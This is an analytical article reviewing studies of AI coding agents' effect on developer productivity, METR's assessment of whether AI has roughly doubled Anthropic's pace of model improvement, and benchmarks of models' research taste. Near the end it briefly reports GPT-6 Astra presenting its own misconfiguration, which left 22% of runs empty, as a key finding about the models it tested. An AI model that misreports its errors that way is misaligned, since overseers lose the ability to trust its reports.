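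Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more.

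There is little sign that people split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review changed much more. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Still, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem and decide to undo it, so the reversal rate would miss code that works but is becoming harder to maintain.

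The gain was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Microsoft saw a smaller gain across a much larger workforce. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of its engineers during the first four months of 2026. Those who adopted agents merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the period. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the figure measures the added benefit of agents. Busy engineers were more likely to try agents, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for that. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns one of the two tools studied.

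### From lines of code to downloads

A merged pull request is a long way from a product people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages along that path, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

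The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; agents that work while the programmer watches; and agents that work alone. The table adds up the estimated effects of all three on each measure, and lists the measures in order from the furthest from value to the closest.

| Measure | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) | How it can rise without adding value |
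|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 | Agents write longer code for the same job |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 | Developers save smaller batches |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | Developers split up work or approve their own changes too easily |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Developers start projects and abandon them |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 | New versions change very little |
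| Early use of new apps, across whole app stores | No increase | Advertising brings in people who soon stop using the app |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because agents that work alone add commits but can't publish releases. Excluding these agents, commits rose by about 140%.

People often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make any tool look productive. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no lasting increase in commits. People who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, made 23% more commits. Supervised AI agents raised commits by 109%, so busy periods can explain only a small part of the gain.

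Why does so much of it disappear on the way to a release? Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work such as testing and review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that work. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

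(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts that the number of files changed would be multiplied by 1.54 and, after four more stages, releases by 1.09. The measured values were 1.51 and 1.10, though the researchers chose the formula's two constants to fit these data. According to the formula, even unlimited code would multiply files changed by only 1.59 and releases by 1.09, so autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain it could. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than this 9% limit, so they probably help with later stages as well as with writing code.

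The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. But the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps, even good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out improvements to existing apps and software that companies write for their own use, so they don't show that AI-assisted programming has produced nothing of value.

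How much people use software is the closest measure of its value, but use changes slowly and depends on much besides programming. Releases are easier to link to developers' work, but counting them can understate progress. If a team with monthly releases doubles its pull requests, each release contains twice as many changes, but the number of releases stays the same. Pull requests respond quickly and are a reasonable measure of activity if someone other than the author reviews them. Line counts are almost useless as a measure of value now that agents write so much code.

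### Whether a higher-scoring model helps

Most of these studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. A newer one, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), compares models. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. The study compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

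Five ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result, a statistically insignificant change of −0.9 points. Hua also counted the pull requests developers got merged each week. Those who switched to a new model gained 2.4% relative to those who didn't, with an interval from a 4.9% loss to a 10.2% gain.

The share of pull requests merged was a poor measure because it could hardly rise: developers who switched models were already getting 94.5% of theirs merged. In a sample from the Fable 5 comparison, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge usually shows only that the developer was satisfied with their own work. The weekly count is better evidence because it has no upper limit. But it compares only one week before each upgrade with one week after, and at He and colleagues' company the gains built up over months. The result also doesn't rule out an improvement of up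 to 10%.

Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a better model will raise output only once people trust it with harder jobs.

Other evidence is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the earliest users of Claude Code levelled off in mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. In a separate study at one company, He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases. But by the third release, only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

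In the METR review, maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers judged 296 AI patches without being told who wrote them, along with human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR's estimate of one-half already adjusts for this strictness. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share of patches that maintainers would accept. This hints that scores overstate progress, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the best model at each date.

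Maintainers in METR's review were outsiders judging an agent's only attempt. Hua's developers could ask for corrections before opening a pull request, and then usually approved it themselves. This helps explain why about half of AI patches failed in METR's study while nearly all succeeded in Hua's.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures in research on AI and programmers' productivity, with a typical study using five. METR timed single tasks, He and colleagues counted pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues tracked work through to release. AI could shorten some tasks and greatly increase the number of proposed changes but still add few products, because people have to decide what to build, test it and review it.

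AI's effect also depends on the project. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. METR's first trial tested experienced developers on projects they knew well, where AI had the least to add.

Studies of older tools disagree about who benefits. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 4,867 developers in which the average gain was 26%, with most of the gains among juniors. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* covers the work of about 160,000 programmers up to the end of 2024 and reports that the gains went to experienced programmers.

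Finishing a task quickly can also make the next one harder. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, randomly giving each either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend the game without an agent, the agent group lost most of its advantage. The students used GPT-4.1, an old model, and professionals may check an agent's work more carefully. But if the effect also occurs at work, a count of finished tasks will miss problems that appear only when somebody has to change the code.

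### What a trial with current agents would need

Only the randomised studies fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of person who chooses to use it. Demirer and colleagues and He and colleagues found no upward trend in output before people adopted AI, which is reassuring, but developers may still have adopted it just as they reached work that suited it. Users' choices did not determine the timing of the Fable 5 ban, but the main outcome Hua measured was insensitive.

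A new trial would first need a comparison that developers will accept. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks that suit AI, but would make the work less realistic. Assigning AI by developer would still lose those who refuse to work without it. A company could avoid refusals by giving a new model to some teams a few months before others, since waiting for an upgrade is easier to accept than giving up AI. That would measure the benefit of a better model rather than of AI as a whole.

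It would be better for the trial to assign agents to whole teams than to individuals, because colleagues review one another's code. If half of a team used a stronger agent and opened twice as many pull requests, the other half would spend more time reviewing them and less on their own work. The drop in the second group's output would make the stronger agent look more helpful than it is.

The researchers would also have to record time spent on review and correction, along with releases, use and later faults, and the trial would have to run long enough for these to appear. The company in the study by He and colleagues took ten months to reach its target. The trial would also have to be large. For METR's 47 new developers, the confidence interval was 24 percentage points wide, and halving it would take about four times as much data. Participants in a six-month trial would probably finish with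 different models from the ones they started with, since Anthropic upgraded its Opus and Sonnet models eight times between February and September 2026.

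## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI developer's goal is to build better models, so if coding agents speed up its work, its models should improve faster than they used to. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on this.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not try those models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

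METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models for its analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through the analysis it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

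METR does not seem to have gone in expecting a large effect. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The main public measurement in the assessment is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by item response theory, a statistical method that people first used for school tests. It estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. In a simple version, a model of capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

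1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. Not every model has to take every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap to link them.

Suppose k is 0.1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 100, and a hard one has a difficulty of 130. A model with a capability of 120 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 130 would score 95% and 50%. The second model is ten points higher on the index, but the two would look similar on the easy benchmark alone.

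According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the ones Epoch AI publishes.

To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first is the progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster capability is improving than in the earlier period. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the multiplier would be 1.9. METR estimated a multiplier of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

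The calculation assumes that ten points always represent the same amount of progress, which no capability scale guarantees. It also gets less reliable as models approach full marks, which METR says is increasingly a problem with Anthropic's benchmarks. In the example above, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 52% adds 0.8 points to the index, but raising it from 95% to 97% adds 5.3. Near the top of the scale, a few badly written questions can therefore have a large effect.

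### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise in the data under METR's preferred analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, its broad conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data. For example, it counted only the models that set a new record, or all the main releases from three developers. One method filled in the days between records with a straight line, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. METR's range is wider, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

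Including other developers' models lowered METR's estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. It could also be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own models the better guide to its progress. If the index has recently risen by 19 points a year, a multiplier of 1.4 implies an earlier rate of about 13.6 points, compared with 10 for 1.9. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from the rate of progress they imply before October 2025. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the true acceleration might be smaller.

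The wider industry was already progressing faster during METR's comparison period. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, almost exactly when that period begins. Today's pace would look even faster compared with the pace in 2022 or 2023.

That earlier jump was about the same size as the one METR measured at Anthropic, but it came when AI could do little research. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A new training method can nearly double the slope of the index without AI helping with the research, so the slope alone cannot show that AI caused the latest change.

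### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's overall pace is 1.9 to 2 times the old one, 80% of the increase corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.7 to 1.8 from AI alone. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

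As Cotra points out, part of METR's case for crediting AI is redacted. In the public part, METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Tadepalli's argument about extra compute for experiments could still hold, because a company can run many more experiments without enlarging its final training runs.

Bot Mutiny describes METR's list of the evidence it saw but could not discuss, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because outsiders cannot otherwise check how fast Anthropic's methods are improving. Cotra estimates that if AI doubled the overall pace of progress, those methods should be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Outsiders also can't test Tadepalli's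 explanation, because they would need to compare the growth in experiment compute with the dates on which progress sped up.

Anthropic says the redactions remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is plausible because knowing how much a rival's methods have improved would help a competitor decide what to copy. Even full publication might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides remain significantly uncertain.

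METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Whatever part of the speed-up is due to AI has come mostly from people working with agents.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had publicly given a lower figure, writing in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to be very informative.

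METR also read the private version of the report, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and with an interval as wide as the one METR later found for the index, no available measurement could have shown whether the company's acceleration was above or below two.

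The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra, the threshold is reached if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation, rather than more compute or other inputs, is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

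In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observation. The policy doesn't distinguish between meeting the threshold on observation and on expectation, so the company could treat it as met without deciding whether AI had already doubled its pace. The policy also requires less proof of cause than METR's estimate of 80% might suggest, because automation only has to be a plausible explanation.

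### What the staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

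AI changes what work people choose to do, which can make estimates of the time it saves too high. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

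METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answers and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

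Others doubted the fourfold figure itself, as in Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. The post asks Anthropic to publish its leaders' own estimates, with precise definitions, and says it would be better for a third party to interview employees and managers.

Under Cotra's square-root formula, a fourfold uplift in labour would double the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of all progress, the overall pace would rise by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. The informal staff reports that Cotra cited in November put the uplift at about twelvefold. Some of the rise from four to twelve is probably real, since the models had improved, but the two figures are a poor basis for a trend because the first comes from a poll with a careful question and the second from informal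 impressions.

### From lines of code to faster researchers

Anthropic also counts the code its engineers merge, a measure that does not depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged on average eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's first time-horizon study, worked out how much faster a researcher would have to be for such a rise to make sense. He used his own assumptions, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with them.

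Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning, reading and interpreting results. If each took half of a researcher's time before AI, then in the simplest version, a Cobb-Douglas formula, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. A cautious assumption is that AI speeds up only the coding. Under this formula the best division of time does not change, so the researcher does as much other work as before. Eight times as much code then raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

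Code may be better or worse at replacing other work than this formula implies. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula that has an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI makes an hour of coding s times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, their overall uplift u is

u = (0.5 × s^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

The amount of code they produce depends on how fast they code and how much of their time they now spend coding. It rises by a factor of s^σ × u^(1−σ), which has to equal eight. Solving the two equations together gives the following results.

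| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up of coding itself | Share of time spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well extra code can replace other work. When it is a poor replacement, sensible researchers spend less time coding, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough when it is a good replacement, because researchers then spend most of their time coding.

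The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the central estimate of 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the uplift from 2.8 to 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues thinks it possible that code is 1.5 times as wordy as before and that, after correcting for this, half of it is nearly worthless. The uplift would then be 1.6. The estimate also depends on how much of a researcher's time went to coding before AI. If it was 30% instead of half, the original figure falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

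Kwa replies that Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code cannot explain most of the increase. He estimates that the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5 times.

The GitHub data give more reason for doubt. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by 30%, and estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it. With that elasticity, Kwa's equations would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take only 1.5% of researchers' time, neither of which is believable. So either code replaces other work better inside Anthropic than on GitHub, or Anthropic's staff produce a lot of code that adds little.

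By Cotra's formula, even an uplift of 2.8 would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, well short of a doubling. But this estimate is for the second quarter and leaves out any help that AI gives with reading, planning and analysis. METR's estimate runs to October and covers all of the research. The two are compatible if AI also helps a good deal with those other tasks, or if it became much more useful over the summer.

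### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise at OpenAI in 2026, but they tested how well the company monitors its agents, not how fast its models improve.

OpenAI reports, for example, that its agents do three days of work for each day a human researcher works. The company's figures mostly measure activity, so they are weaker evidence of a speedup than a measured change in the pace of research.

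In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one direct measure of the company's progress, its trend in pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the loss falls over time at both companies. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company's progress in reinforcement learning could therefore speed up a great deal without visibly changing its loss curve. The curve also does not show whether people or agents found the improvements.

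Google DeepMind's clearest example is an algorithm that AI designed and the company then used in training. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version. The models then make further changes to the best versions. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in training a model. This made one important piece of the training software 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the piece had taken only about 5% of training time.

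This is recursive improvement, because Gemini models helped make Gemini's training more efficient, but a 1% saving is small compared with the field's normal pace. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, ordinary progress produces a 1% saving in less than two days. Even if it only halves each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a 1% saving takes about five days. Google DeepMind also said that this kind of optimisation used to take engineers weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. That speedup may matter more than the 1% saving if agents can repeat it across hundreds of components.

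The AlphaEvolve results are a year and a half old, and they don't show how many such improvements Google's current agents find. A comparison between companies would need the same figures from each. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures and gives Anthropic's own numbers for each: how much of a company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The first is the most relevant to the speed-up, but it measures AI's share of the work, and AI could do most of the work without the company's models improving any faster than before.

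## Can models choose good research as well as write code?

People still choose most of the research directions at Anthropic. If that doesn't change, the speed at which they can pick good experiments will limit progress, however fast agents run them.

Choosing good research ideas also saves computing power. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five gets twice as many improvements from the same chips as one whose ideas work one time in ten. AI researchers call this skill research taste, which covers choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models, describes it as a multiplier on compute efficiency.

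### Testing ideas separately from code

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and learn from them once someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in areas such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in training data.

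The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the score. The researcher then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

Human experts and models worked through the same coding agent under the same limits, so their own programming skill gave neither an advantage. Differences in how clearly they explain an experiment can still affect the results. Working through the agent does not seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it served as both researcher and coding agent.

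The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

To compare a model with that baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and divide the time the expert needed to reach it by the time the model needed. The result is the model's compute multiplier. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model had the lower final score after 40 hours, and the expert had passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They take the geometric mean of the multipliers over six runs per task and then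 over the tasks.

This ratio is not very informative for models far better or worse than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into ratios to the experts. For example, if Opus 5.0 were 1.1 times as efficient as the experts, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would score 2.2.

### More efficient than the experts

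Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers varied widely between them. Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may have been no better than the experts.

The comparison favors the humans in one respect, because it sets a model's average run against the best of about three human attempts. The models were also much cheaper. A run with Opus 5.5 averaged $282, including chip time, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

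Multipliers doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months). But the quality of the final results, measured as the improvement over a simple starting solution, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear sign of a speed-up.

Both trends can occur together because scores rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model's score is always one-ninth higher. The model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its compute multiplier is 2, although its final score is only 11% higher. Recent models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but their best results have improved far more slowly. The compute multiplier matters more to a company that wants many ordinary improvements from limited chips, but it is a poor guide to whether models will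 find something that experts would have missed.

None of the models produced a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' solutions. It found parameter tuning, combinations of published methods and some modified methods, but no components that were new to the literature. It also found none in about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either, as 72% combined known methods, 20% were tuning and 8% modified a known method. This is therefore weak evidence that models are worse than people at inventing, and better evidence that the tasks did not require invention.

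Models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real. Those experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Models are also improving only slowly at predicting how experiments will turn out. Accurate predictions would let them skip experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

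### Hiding the score

In TasteVal, the researcher gets a reliable score within minutes of finishing most experiments. Real research often has no such measure, so Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks. They told the model that its work would be scored, but not how, and showed it no scores along the way.

When the score was hidden, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Each model lost at least half of its efficiency, though with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests to make up for the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

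If multipliers double every three months, losing half is equivalent to losing about three months of progress. If Opus 5.5 lost the same share as Opus 5.0, it would still have a multiplier of about 1.1. The experts never tried these versions of the tasks, and they would probably have lost some efficiency too. On this evidence, a missing score slows models down but doesn't make them useless. However, someone else had still chosen a definite goal for each task.

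### Work that people have to grade

METR gave models tasks with less definite goals. One of the judgment tasks in the November report by Kinniment and colleagues was to design new AI evaluations. METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as borderline on this task but found none of their designs useful. In another task, which Newsroom America describes, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

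METR's ratings of the evaluation designs rose over the past year, but no one can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a similar gap by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had already rated the proposals and discussed their disagreements, and the test kept only pairs on which they were confident, 92 in all. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

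That test treats researchers' preferences as the correct answers, but researchers could be wrong about which project would succeed. The early study that Chan and colleagues cite used benchmark results instead, and AI systems sometimes beat the experts in that study.

### Trying to automate a research group

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the requirements that an employee's work has to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to a model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

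A model with that score has not necessarily done 65% of the work, because it may have met the easier requirements. Models suggested promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

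Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own research may not fix these weaknesses.

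The standard is high, since two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would but fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its staff. The October team had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Leaving out tasks that AI has already mastered makes models look somewhat worse than they are across all of a researcher's work.

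### Better designs than questions

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a political science study, distinguishes research design from the choice of question. Hall and Myers had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders who didn't know which were which compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. They judged GPT-4's designs better than Snyder's only 9% of the time, but for almost all the leading models released since January 2026, they preferred the model's designs.

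Most models still lost on the importance of their questions, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Models may lack a skill that good political scientists have, or there may be too little agreement in the field for anyone to measure that skill. Ideas are easier to judge in AI research, because a developer can eventually find out whether an idea improved a model.

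### Do the results conflict?

Opus 5.5 beat the experts in TasteVal and was also among the models that METR rated as borderline, so a difference between models can't explain why the results differ. They differ partly because the tests set different standards. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people, whereas Epoch AI asked whether it could use the models' work without correcting it, a test that capable people can also fail.

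Feedback explains much of the rest. The studies similarly report that models mostly combine known ideas and don't check enough whether their results are real. These habits do limited harm when every experiment gets a reliable score, because a bad idea scores badly and the model can try another. Without a score, an early mistake can go uncorrected to the end, as when GPT-6 Astra reported its own error as a discovery.

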